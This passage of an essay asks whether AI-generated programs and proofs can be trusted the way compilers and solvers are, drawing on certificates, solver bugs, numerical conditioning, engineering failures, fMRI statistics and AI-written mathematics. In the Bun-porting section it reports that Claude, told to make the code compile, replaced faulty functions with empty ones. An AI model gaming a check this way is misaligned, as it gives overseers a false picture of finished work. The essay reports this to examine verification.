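Trail of Bits' own examples have little to do with randomness. In one, the company asked three leading models to translate into Python a C function that adds 1 to an integer. All three gave the same obvious translation. If the integer is already as large as C allows, adding 1 is undefined in C, while Python produces a larger number. Trail of Bits counts this difference as a change of meaning, and none of the models mentioned it.

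The translation is acceptable by Leroy's definition because it agrees with the source wherever the source doesn't go wrong. Trail of Bits notes that the developer might have been relying on one particular compiler's behavior here. If so, the developer left that requirement out of the C function, which is a specification gap. The agreement between the models is more worrying. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, which is why comparing outputs worked so well for them. If language models tend to miss the same things, comparing their answers will catch fewer errors.

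In the other example, a developer asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to repair a crashing tool that detects copied code. Claude rewrote a function that had been working. This stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output and the existing tests failed. Two file names that differed only in capitalisation had caused the crash, because the developer's operating system treated them as the same name. Producing the same repair every time would not have made it correct.

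Repeatability is still useful. Programmers track down bugs by reproducing them, and past test results apply to a program only if it hasn't changed since. A team can get much of this benefit by saving the generated program and testing that exact copy, but loses it when it asks the AI for a new version. Making the model deterministic wouldn't help much. The O'Reilly essay points out that even a model set to minimise variation can produce different code after someone edits the prompt or updates the model.

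Seemann's other condition, that the translation be well defined, matters more. The prompt "Sort the patients" doesn't meet it, because it doesn't determine which programs count as correct, so nobody can build a sound checker for it. The two sorting clauses do determine which programs are correct, so an AI system that works from them and has its output checked meets the condition.

A specification still leaves more undecided than the source code given to a compiler. If ten patients are equally urgent, the specification's two clauses allow any of 3,628,800 orders, while the source code of a typical sorting function determines one. A programmer using a compiler has already made these decisions in the source, whether or not she noticed, but when she writes a specification she has to know which decisions are worth making, which is the skill the critics expect people to lose.

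### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

In May 2026 an AI system did something close to a compiler's job when it translated Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to do this. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, so he has an interest in the result. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig and had suffered from many memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it. The Rust compiler rejects many of these errors in ordinary Rust code.

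Sumner did not have to write a specification from scratch, because the Zig source and Bun's tests together served as one. The source already showed what each file should do, and he asked for a mechanical port with as few changes in behaviour as possible. The tests were in TypeScript, a third language, so he could also run them on the new version.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to match Zig patterns to Rust ones, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. One copy of Claude then translated each file, two more looked for mistakes, and another fixed them. The first complete draft did not work, and at one point the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors. When Sumner asked Claude to make everything compile, it began replacing faulty functions with empty ones, which still compile. He stopped this by changing the instructions to the reviewing copies.

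The port took 11 days. Sumner merged it once the whole test suite passed on every platform, which on Linux meant almost 1.4 million checks. Even so, the account on Bun's website lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and stopped working. The developers have since fixed all of them.

Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but means different things. An *assertion* checks that something is true at a given point in a program. In Zig, the code inside an assertion runs in every version of the program, but in the Rust form that Claude chose, it runs only in the version that developers use for debugging. One assertion contained a call that added a file to a list, so the released version stopped adding the file while the debugging version worked normally. A proof of semantic preservation would have required exact definitions of both languages,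 but it could not have succeeded with this mistake in place. The tests could miss the mistake because they covered only the cases that somebody had thought to test.

Kelley, whose relations with the Bun team had soured, asks why tests that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million new lines. He has a point, since the full suite passed before the merge and still missed the regressions. But the tests weren't the only check. The reviewing copies of Claude looked for differences from the Zig code, and Sumner read much of the new code next to the old. The Rust compiler also checks the code, although some of its guarantees don't apply to the about 4% that is in blocks marked "unsafe".

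Early experience with the port seems good. By the Bun team's count, the new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used the port since June, and Sumner says that hardly anyone noticed the change. The programmer Willison (2026) confirmed that Claude Code uses the port by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the copy on his computer. On 20 August, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first full release in Rust.

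The port is encouraging for anyone who hopes to check an AI system's work against an existing program. It doesn't show that people can rely on programs they can't understand, because Sumner kept the structure of the Zig code so that his team could maintain the result. He says anyone who understands the Zig version will understand the Rust one. The specification also came from five years of building and repairing Bun. A team that asks an AI system for a program unlike any the team has built will have no such code to compare it with, and will have to decide for itself what to test.

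## What lets people use solvers and numerical libraries without knowing how they work?

Solvers support the abstraction-layer reply better than compilers do. A compiler translates a program that somebody wrote, whereas a solver receives only a list of requirements, and its answer may be one that nobody has seen before or can explain. Users can still be sure the answer is right, because many solvers can produce a certificate with it.

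### A linear program and its certificate

Suppose a nurse has four hours to divide between two clinics. She sees three patients an hour in the first clinic and two an hour in the second, and the first clinic's room is free for only three hours. If x and y are the hours she spends in each, the hospital wants to

maximise 3x + 2y, subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

This is a *linear program*, a problem whose goal and constraints involve only sums of fixed multiples of the variables. A solver returns x = 3 and y = 1, which gives 11 patients. Anyone can check that this schedule obeys the constraints, but that doesn't rule out another schedule that reaches 12.

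The solver can prove this by supplying two numbers, 2 and 1. Multiply the constraint x + y ≤ 4 by 2, multiply x ≤ 3 by 1, and add the results:

2(x + y) + x ≤ 8 + 3, which is 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

Every permitted schedule satisfies both constraints, so it also satisfies their sum. The left-hand side of the sum is the number of patients, so no schedule can include more than 11 patients.

The same method works for any linear program. Write the constraints as Ax ≤ b with x ≥ 0, and the quantity to maximise as c·x. The certificate is a list u of multipliers, one for each constraint and none of them negative, such that every entry of uA is at least as large as the matching entry of c. Then every permitted x satisfies

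c·x ≤ (uA)·x ≤ u·b.

If the multipliers u make u·b equal to the value of the solver's answer, that answer is optimal. The strong duality theorem guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the program has an optimal solution. Finding them may take the solver hours, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

Multipliers can also prove that a request is impossible. If the hospital insisted on 12 patients, it would add the constraint 3x + 2y ≥ 12, which contradicts the sum above. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) uses such multipliers, called Farkas coefficients, as certificates for arithmetic inside a larger solver.

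The hospital's staff need to know what the constraints leave out, but not how the solver found its answer or whether its code has bugs. If the nurse takes half an hour to walk between the clinics, she can't see 11 patients, but the multipliers 2 and 1 still prove that 11 is the maximum of the program the hospital wrote. Analysts often repair a model when its answer is absurd, but 11 looks reasonable.

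### Proving that no solution exists

A *satisfiability solver*, or SAT solver, decides whether some choice of true and false values meets every requirement in a list. Each requirement is a *clause*, such as "x is true or y is false". If the answer is yes, the solver also returns the values, and the user can check them by substituting them into the clauses. A bare "no" gives the user nothing to check. Philipp points out that people often hope for "no". An analyst who asks whether any attack on a system exists hopes that none does, and a wrong "no" falsely reassures her.

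Philipp shows how to certify a "no" with four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

If x is false, clause 1 forces y to be true, and clause 2 fails. So x must be true, and the solver can record this as clause 5. Clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 fails, so the clauses have no solution.

A *proof log* is a record of such steps, which the solver writes as it works. The most common format in 2016 was DRAT (deletion resolution asymmetric tautology). A DRAT log lists the clauses that the solver adds and deletes, but it doesn't identify the earlier clauses that justify each addition, so the checker has to search for them. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced LRAT, which adds hints. In the example, the hint for clause 5 is "1, 2" and the hint for the final contradiction is "5, 3, 4". The checker looks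 up those clauses in that order instead of searching, which keeps it simple enough for people to prove it correct.

In their set-up, an unproved program reads the solver's DRAT log and adds the hints. A checker that they proved correct with the proof assistant Coq then examines the result. (They built another with a system called ACL2.) Their theorem about the Coq checker amounts to this:

for every formula F and every log P, if the checker accepts P for F, then F has no solution.

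The theorem covers every log, so it holds even if the solver is faulty or the intermediate program adds wrong hints. As with translation validation, the producer could just as well be an AI system.

### The 200-terabyte proof

The best-known proof of this kind concerns *Pythagorean triples*, whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that they can't. Such a division is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included.

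Heule and colleagues gave each number a variable that is true if the number goes in the first group and false if it goes in the second. They turned each triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, into two clauses. One requires at least one of the three numbers to be in the first group, and the other requires at least one to be in the second. They then split the problem into a million cases, which 800 processor cores solved in about two days.

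Some steps in the log do not follow from the clauses. For example, Heule and colleagues placed the number 2,520 in the first group because the two groups are interchangeable. Any solution with 2,520 in the second group becomes one with 2,520 in the first when the groups are swapped, so if there are any solutions, at least one remains. DRAT permits such steps if the checker can confirm that they don't eliminate every solution.

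The complete log took up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which others can regenerate it, and wrote that such proofs are "a giant heap of random information" to a human reader. They could explain the last step. In every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824 with 2,520 in the first group, 5,180 and 5,865 are also in the first group, while 625 and 7,800 are in the second. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't go in either group. But nobody has a short explanation of why those four numbers must be in those groups.

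Later in 2016, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* reported that a program formally proven correct had checked a regenerated proof. Solving had taken 508 days of processor time, and checking took 2,608 days. Checking a certificate is simpler than solving because the checker never has to search, but it can take more processor time.

Heule and colleagues write that their result holds "provided that its encoding as a propositional formula is correct". They consider the program that wrote the clauses, which is 19 lines of C, short enough to check by hand. So people can trust the result if they understand what a Pythagorean triple is and can read 19 lines of code. The case is unusually favourable to the reply, however, because mathematicians had stated the question exactly, in a sentence, long before anyone could answer it. People specifying a hospital or a bridge don't start with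 an exact one-sentence statement of the problem.

### Wrong answers from solvers

Many engineers use solvers without certificates. *SMT solvers* (for satisfiability modulo theories) extend SAT solvers to arithmetic, text, sets and other kinds of data, and some program verification tools depend on them. Verus, which verifies Rust programs, turns the question of whether a program could violate its specification into a series of queries for the SMT solver Z3. It accepts the program if Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query. If any of those results is wrong, a faulty program can pass.

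Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, tested Z3 and another leading solver, CVC4. Their tool replaces an operator in an existing formula with another that fits in the same place, such as "greater than" with "equals". It then compares the two solvers' answers, as Csmith does with compilers. In a year they reported 1,092 bugs, of which the developers confirmed 819. Of these, 184 were soundness bugs, 157 in Z3 and 27 in CVC4, in which the solver gave the wrong answer about whether a formula had a solution.

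In one case, Z3 said that no number a satisfies

2a / a = a / a = 1.

Z3's answer is wrong because the standard for SMT solvers lets division by zero take any value, so a = 0 is a solution if 0 / 0 counts as 1. A user who checked the answer with ordinary algebra would have agreed with it, since 2a / a is normally 2.

Other researchers using different methods also found wrong answers. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020) reports 29 critical bugs in three mature solvers. *Once4All* (2025) reports 43 confirmed bugs in Z3 and cvc5, the successor to CVC4. Most only caused crashes, but four were soundness bugs. Three of the Z3 bugs had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

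The tools generate strange formulas on purpose, so these counts are not failure rates. Winterer and colleagues call both solvers very stable and reliable, and before such testing began, people had reported fewer than 150 soundness bugs in Z3 in over three years. Still, ordinary use had missed many of the bugs, and new ones keep turning up. Philipp found that Z3, in its default settings, wrongly returned "unsatisfiable" for a problem that requires a subset B of {0, 1, 2, 3] to contain 0 and the union of B with itself to have four members. The full set {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution. He also found that clasp, a solver for logic programs, sometimes reported a solution as optimal when it could find a better one under a different setting.

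A sound checker would reject the certificate for any of these wrong answers, but the checker has to be sound too. A widely used but unproved LRAT checker accepted a "proof" that these two clauses have no solution:

- x or y
- not x or y

The checker drat-trim, which has no proof of correctness, read −010 as −8 because it treated numbers with a leading zero as base eight. Philipp's checkers, which have proofs of correctness, rejected every bad certificate. AI agents wrote all of the code and proofs for Philipp's checkers, and a human reviewed only the specifications.

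Certificates are also less available for SMT solvers than for SAT solvers. According to Philipp, existing SMT checkers either lack proofs and skip some steps, or cover only part of what the solvers do, and systems that pair a language model with a program verifier generally just trust the verifier's solver. The 300-line proof checker Tegmark describes would require trusting much less code than Z3 does. When Verus accepts an AI-written program, it relies on a large solver that has given wrong answers in the past.

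Even a valid certificate can belong to the wrong problem. Users of SMT solvers often add an assumption, ask a question and then withdraw the assumption. Philipp found that Sundance, a new solver, ignored the withdrawals and combined all the assumptions into one problem. When a withdrawn assumption contradicted the rest, Sundance answered "unsatisfiable" and supplied a correct proof about the combined problem, and Philipp's proved LRAT checker accepted it. His SMT checkers prevent this by reading the user's original file instead of the solver's version of it. No checker can compare that file with what the user had in mind, and people make mistakes in formal statements too.

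### Why a small error in the equations can mean a large error in the answer

Numerical libraries make a weaker promise than solvers with certificates. They do arithmetic with a fixed number of digits, usually about 16, so their answers are nearly always slightly wrong. How wrong they are depends partly on the user's problem. Take these two equations:

x + y = 2
x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The solution is x = 1 and y = 1. Suppose somebody proposes x = 0 and y = 2 instead. The first equation holds exactly, and the left side of the second comes to 2.0002, which is off by only 0.0001. So (0, 2) fits the equations closely, but both of its values are off by 1.

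Numerical analysts use three quantities to describe this. The equations are Ax = b, x is the true solution, and z is the proposed one.

- The *residual* is r = b − Az, the amount by which the proposed solution misses the equations.
- The *backward error* is the smallest relative change to the problem that would make the proposed solution exactly right. If only b may change, it is ‖r‖ / ‖b‖, where ‖ ‖ measures the size of a vector or matrix.
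- The *condition number* is κ = ‖A‖ ‖A⁻¹‖, which limits how much the problem can magnify a relative change in b.

The bound that links them is

‖x − z‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ κ · ‖r‖ / ‖b‖.

The relative error in the answer is at most the condition number times the backward error. Since r = A(x − z), the error x − z equals A⁻¹r, so its size is at most ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖r‖. Since b = Ax, the size of b is at most ‖A‖ ‖x‖. Combining the two inequalities proves the bound.

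In the example, ignoring signs, the size of a vector is its largest entry and the size of a matrix is its largest row total. The backward error is 0.0001 / 2.0001, or about 0.00005. The condition number is about 40,004, so the bound allows a relative error of up to about 200%, and the actual error is 100%. If the second equation were x − y = 0, the condition number would be 2, and a residual of 0.0001 could shift x or y by at most 0.0001.

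The two equations describe lines that are almost parallel, so a slight shift in one line moves the crossing point a long way. A better algorithm wouldn't help if the figure 2.0001 came from an instrument accurate to three decimal places. The instrument couldn't distinguish 2.0001 from 2.0002, and with 2.0002 on the right-hand side the exact solution is (0, 2).

A good library routine guarantees a small backward error, meaning that its answer exactly solves a problem very close to the one the user gave it. It can't guarantee an accurate answer to every problem, because accuracy also depends on the problem's condition number. Many libraries can estimate that number, but the user has to know why it matters.

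It also matters to specification writers. Someone who wants accurate values of x and y might well specify "a residual below 0.001", which is easy to check. A sound checker would then accept (0, 2). A writer who knows about condition numbers would see this gap in the specification, and could close it by limiting the error itself and using the bound to check that the limit is met.

### The Sleipner A platform

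In August 1991, engineers were lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a Norwegian fjord to prepare for attaching its deck when a wall failed and the base sank. Nobody was hurt, but the loss came to about $700 million, according to NAFEMS, an association for engineers who use simulation software.

The base consisted largely of 24 hollow cells, each 12 metres across. The failure began in a *tricell*, a triangular frame where cells meet. The designers had calculated the forces there using the *finite element method*, which divides a structure into a *mesh* of small pieces, assumes a simple pattern of movement within each piece and solves the resulting equations for them all. If the mesh is too coarse where forces change sharply, the computed forces can be badly wrong even when the program solves its equations correctly. As NAFEMS explains, the computed stresses usually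 balance the loads only approximately, so engineers refine the mesh to reduce the imbalance.

The designers used NASTRAN, a popular finite element program. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF reports that their model underestimated the shear stresses in the tricell by 47%, so the real stresses were almost twice the computed ones. Shear is the tendency of one part of a wall to slide past the next. The wall that failed had no stirrups, the steel loops that help concrete resist shear. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* says the designers omitted them because the finite element analysis had seriously underestimated the load. The tricell could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the designers had continued the stirrups higher up the wall or made some other steel bars about half a metre longer.

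Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that the builder, Norwegian Contractors, tested eight full-scale sections and that the results confirmed the causes the investigators had identified. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) blames two simultaneous errors, the inaccurate analysis and the poor arrangement of the steel. Neither this account nor SINTEF's blames a bug in NASTRAN.

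A certificate that NASTRAN had solved its equations correctly wouldn't have saved the platform, because the model didn't represent the tricell well. A simple hand calculation might have revealed the problem. If water presses evenly with pressure p on a wall of length L between two similar supports, each support has to carry half the load, or pL/2 per metre of height. This follows from the balance of forces and needs no mesh. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise based on the accident, says that engineers can often predict from experience where the critical sections will be, and that in the tricell they could also have predicted the size of the shear force.

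This is domain knowledge, so the case doesn't show that engineers must understand how NASTRAN solves equations. But people could lose this kind of knowledge if software always did their structural calculations. One lesson of the 1997 paper is that teachers should put renewed emphasis on basic structural mechanics.

### False positives in brain imaging

The failure in brain-imaging software was harder to notice because it caused no physical accident. Functional MRI (fMRI) records activity in thousands of small blocks of the brain, called *voxels*, while people perform a task. To find regions that respond to the task, researchers often use *cluster inference*. They pick out voxels whose activity passes a first threshold, then check whether neighbouring voxels form a cluster too large to be a coincidence. The software calculates how large chance clusters tend to be. If the user asks for an error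 rate of 5%, at most 5% of analyses should report any cluster when there is no real effect.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested this promise with scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They ran three million random group analyses as if the people had been performing tasks. Since there was no task, any effect the software reported was false. *Cluster failure* found that the usual methods in the three main packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, were safe, even overcautious, for testing each voxel separately, but invalid for testing clusters. Functional MRI was 25 years old by then, and nobody had validated its most common statistical methods on real data.

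Neighbouring voxels tend to resemble one another, and the software must account for how far this resemblance extends. The packages assumed that it fades quickly with distance, following a bell-shaped curve, and that it is the same all over the brain. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, report that neither assumption held. In real scans the resemblance extends further, so chance produces larger clusters than the software allows for, and some of them are wrongly reported as discoveries. The methods performed well when the first threshold was strict (p = 0.001) and poorly when it was lenient (p = 0.01).

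Users couldn't fix this by asking for a lower error rate. When Eklund and colleagues lowered the permitted rate in FSL from 5% to 1%, false positives should have fallen by 80%, but they fell by only about 30%. Comparing the packages, a method that reveals problems in compilers, wouldn't have revealed this one either, because all three made similar assumptions.

An alternative called a permutation test doesn't need these assumptions, because it reshuffles the data many times to see how large chance clusters become. It kept false positives at the stated rate in comparisons between two groups, but sometimes failed to when researchers analysed a single group. Eklund and colleagues traced those failures partly to signals near large veins in some of the scans. Users therefore needed to know the conditions under which even this safer test could fail.

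The 2016 paper also overstated its consequences by saying that its results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies". Nichols later explained that 40,000 was roughly the number of all fMRI studies, according to Discover's *Cluster Failure*. The journal at first declined to print a correction, according to Discover (2016), but later printed one. The NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) says that the results question "a number of" studies and may matter for weakly significant findings. In 2018, Eklund and colleagues estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 published studies had used the most troublesome setting. They can't say how many of these reached false conclusions, partly because few researchers had shared their data.

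Some critics disputed the test itself, pointing out that everyone in the resting scans had the same imaginary task schedule, so the "false" clusters might reflect something real that people happened to do at the same moments. Eklund and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different random schedule for each person, and the excess of false positives remained. In a commentary on the paper, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) observed that the results also depend heavily on the resolution to which the software converts the scans, a setting that Eklund and colleagues had left at its default and not discussed.

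Two of SPM's developers, Flandin and Friston, replied in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2017). They agreed that cluster inference fails with a lenient first threshold, but called this failure well known and consistent with the theory behind the method. That may be a fair defence of the theory. But if the problem was well known to specialists, the researchers behind those 2,500 studies either had not heard of it or had ignored it. The software accepted the lenient setting and returned results that looked like any others.

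This limits the second step of the abstraction-layer reply, which says that safety comes from a contract, not from knowing how a tool works. Users of SPM could safely ignore how it calculates, just as users of a linear-programming solver can, but they had to know the conditions under which its stated 5% error rate was accurate. To judge whether their own scans met those conditions, they had to know something about the noise in brain scans.

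## What is lost when every output is new?

People may trust a tool they don't understand because they have checked its answer, as the hospital can by multiplying out a linear program's certificate. Or they may trust it because they know its past answers turned out well, which is why most programmers trust a compiler. When an AI system makes something new for each request, people can check the result as well as before, but past results are a poorer guide to whether the new one is right.

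If an AI system invents a sorting method unlike any other and a sound checker accepts it, the method's novelty is no reason to doubt that it satisfies the two sorting clauses.

The two clauses don't cover ties, running time or memory use. If the hospital has used the same sorting routine for ten years, it has fairly good evidence about all three, because problems would probably have come up by now. The hospital has no such history with a function that an AI system wrote this morning.

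### How much a clean record supports

Suppose a tool fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could be without making such a clean record very surprising, statisticians often set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

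p ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 trials without a failure is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, such a run would happen less than 5% of the time. A single failure in the run would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials.

Records are weak evidence about rare disasters. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and supporting that figure by the rule of three would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Short records support very little. At 95% confidence, ten trials without a failure give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, and one such trial gives an upper bound of 95%.

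The rule also assumes that the next case comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Suppose the sorting function has worked on 3,000 nights without a complaint. If those were quiet nights with few ties, they are weak evidence of how it will perform on the night when a coach crash brings in forty equally urgent people. The trials must also be independent. If a tester ran the function 3,000 times on the same thirty lists of patients, she has closer to thirty trials, and her bound is about 10%.

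Yang and colleagues' random programs, which looked unlike anything people write, exposed this weakness in the records of long-trusted compilers.

### Compilers also produce new outputs

A defender of the reply can object that compiled programs are new too. Nobody has seen the machine code for a program written this morning, but programmers trust it because of the compiler's record. An AI system could perhaps build a similar record.

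An AI system's track record can support trust in its routine work. If a team has carefully reviewed 3,000 small functions from the system and found no faults, it can reasonably expect few faults in the next function of that kind. But a compiler handles a new program by applying the same rules to familiar kinds of expressions and statements, most of which other programs have already used. It is much harder to say what an unprecedented bridge joint has in common with an AI system's earlier work. People will most want advanced AI for problems nobody has solved, where its record is least informative. Companies also replace their models often, so some of the record will belong to an older model.

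Testing many copies of one design doesn't solve this. If engineers build and load 3,000 copies of the joint, they learn how much the copies vary. But all the copies have the same shape, so if that shape traps water, every copy has that flaw.

### Requirements nobody wrote down

Familiar solutions often meet requirements that nobody has stated. A standard steel joint drains rainwater, leaves room for a painter's brush and lets inspectors see cracks. The specification might list only loads, dimensions and weight, because engineers choose among known joints and have stopped using the ones that rusted. An AI system searching all possible shapes could return one that meets the specification but collects water.

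Software users also come to depend on behaviour that isn't in any contract. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. He observed that if a system has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody depending on it. If the hospital's old routine happened to keep tied patients in order of arrival, the nurses may have planned their work around that. A replacement that satisfied both clauses but ordered tied patients differently could still disrupt the department.

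Today's AI systems probably inherit many unwritten requirements from the human work they learn from. In an essay for MIT CSAIL, Shavit says current models write code in a familiar style because they trained on code by people. He expects this to change, as it did in chess and Go, where programs first imitated human play, then trained against themselves and made moves that even grandmasters struggle to explain. If he is right, a good record from models that write like people will be weak evidence about later models that don't.

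An early experiment in electronics shows what can happen when a search ignores human design habits. In Thompson's 1996 paper *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, an evolutionary algorithm designed a circuit on a 10 × 10 corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells software can reconnect. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but the circuit had none, and each cell responds in a few billionths of a second, far too fast to time the tones by itself.

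The algorithm began with 50 random circuits. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. It kept the best circuit unchanged, and made the other 49 by recombining and randomly altering circuits, favouring those with higher scores. After about 4,100 generations the best circuit seemed to work perfectly. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

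Thompson then fixed cells' outputs at 0 or 1, watched for any loss of performance, and found that only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. According to the circuit diagram, some of these couldn't have affected the circuit's output because no path connected them to it. Disabling most of these unconnected cells did little harm, but disabling one severely disrupted the circuit, even though its output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suggested that neighbouring cells might be influencing one another through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

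Human designers avoid relying on such effects by dividing a circuit into parts and restricting how the parts interact, because otherwise they couldn't work out what it would do. These restrictions also help a design work on any chip of the same type, even if nobody lists that as a requirement. Thompson's score didn't include that requirement either, and when he moved the best circuit to another region of the same chip, its performance fell by about 7%. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but its output became unsteady when he warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows.

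These failures were mild, and the algorithm repaired one of them. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson proposed scoring future circuits on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This would close the gaps he had found, but it requires an engineer who knows that chips vary in these ways. He acknowledged that no test could cover every combination of conditions.

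Engineers have since used AI to design working hardware they can't explain. In 2024, a Princeton group led by Kaushik Sengupta reported using deep learning to design the metal structures in wireless chips. The shapes look random, and Sengupta said that people cannot really understand them but that they can work better than conventional designs. Engineers can measure how such a chip handles a band of frequencies without understanding the shapes of its metal structures. But they can't tell from that measurement how the chip will age, and they have no older chips of the same design to go by.

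### The checked and unchecked manuscripts

Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison, because a proof checker can examine every step of an argument. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results on open problems. Many came with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI promised to add more in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. At the time of release, 127 of the 372 problems, about a third, had a machine-checkable proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). A later Infobae article, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), gives about 42% of the main results, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

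If a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, readers don't need to worry that its argument is strange. They still have to confirm that the formal theorem means what the manuscript claims, but Lean checks the steps. Without a complete Lean proof, they need an expert who can follow the argument, or a record of how often this model's arguments are wrong.

OpenAI acknowledged that some of the unformalised results might contain errors, and one came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The blogger thezvi points out in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that all three belonged to a cluster without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts,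 in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Experts had only had a day to look, so three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence of a low error rate. All three came from a single mistake, so they don't count as independent failures. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

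The Lean proofs can't serve as a track record for the unchecked manuscripts. With a sound checker, the checked results would all be true even if half of the unchecked ones were false. A useful track record would require experts to examine a random sample of the unchecked manuscripts. If they found no errors in a sample of 100, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 3%.

OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and Sutherland wants the company to publish the ones the model didn't solve. To judge the unchecked manuscripts, readers mainly need to know how often the model reported that it had failed and how often it produced a convincing but wrong proof. thezvi quotes a prompt that told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was open, which may have encouraged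 wrong proofs.

Experts may struggle to fill the gap by reading. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Discarding such texts is usually sensible, because unintelligible proofs from strangers are seldom correct. But that judgement relies on experience with human authors, and may not hold for a model that can write badly and still be right.

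### Does anyone have to understand the layer?

Most programmers couldn't repair a compiler, but some people can. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, argues that production compilers are products of a software community as well as pieces of code. He accepts that all the major ones have bugs, but when a user reports one, the developers can reliably find the fault in the source code and repair it. They also keep tests that would reveal the bug if it returned. He says that nobody can find which of a language model's learned numbers caused a mistake, and that nobody could adjust them correctly even if they did. He notes that researchers are trying to change this but haven't yet succeeded.

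His argument weakens the second step of the abstraction-layer reply, which says that knowledge of how a tool works inside plays no part in its safety. Users don't need that knowledge themselves, but they benefit when other people have it. LLVM's developers, for example, understood its code well enough to fix the bugs that Yang and colleagues reported.

Reuse also concentrates attention on one tool. So many programs are compiled with GCC that even a rare bug has a fair chance of turning up, and one repair protects every later user. A new output starts with no users. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his specialty. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Many of the 722 manuscripts will probably have very few readers who can find a mistake.

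A team can preserve some of what it learns even if it can't repair the AI system. Once a nurse has complained about ties, the programmer can add a clause to the specification and require every later sorting function to satisfy it, whichever model writes it. But this doesn't correct the model, which may make the same mistake next week in a program that schedules operations, whose specification lacks that clause. By contrast, when a compiler's developers fix a bug, every program that would have triggered it benefits.

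John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that someone can rationally believe a claim without having the evidence for it if she has good reason to think somebody else has it. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out the whole experiment alone. By this standard, a programmer can reasonably trust a compiler she has never read. But Hardwig's physicists collectively had the evidence. If no engineer can explain a bridge joint designed by an AI system, its users have no expert to defer to, unless the system itself counts as one.

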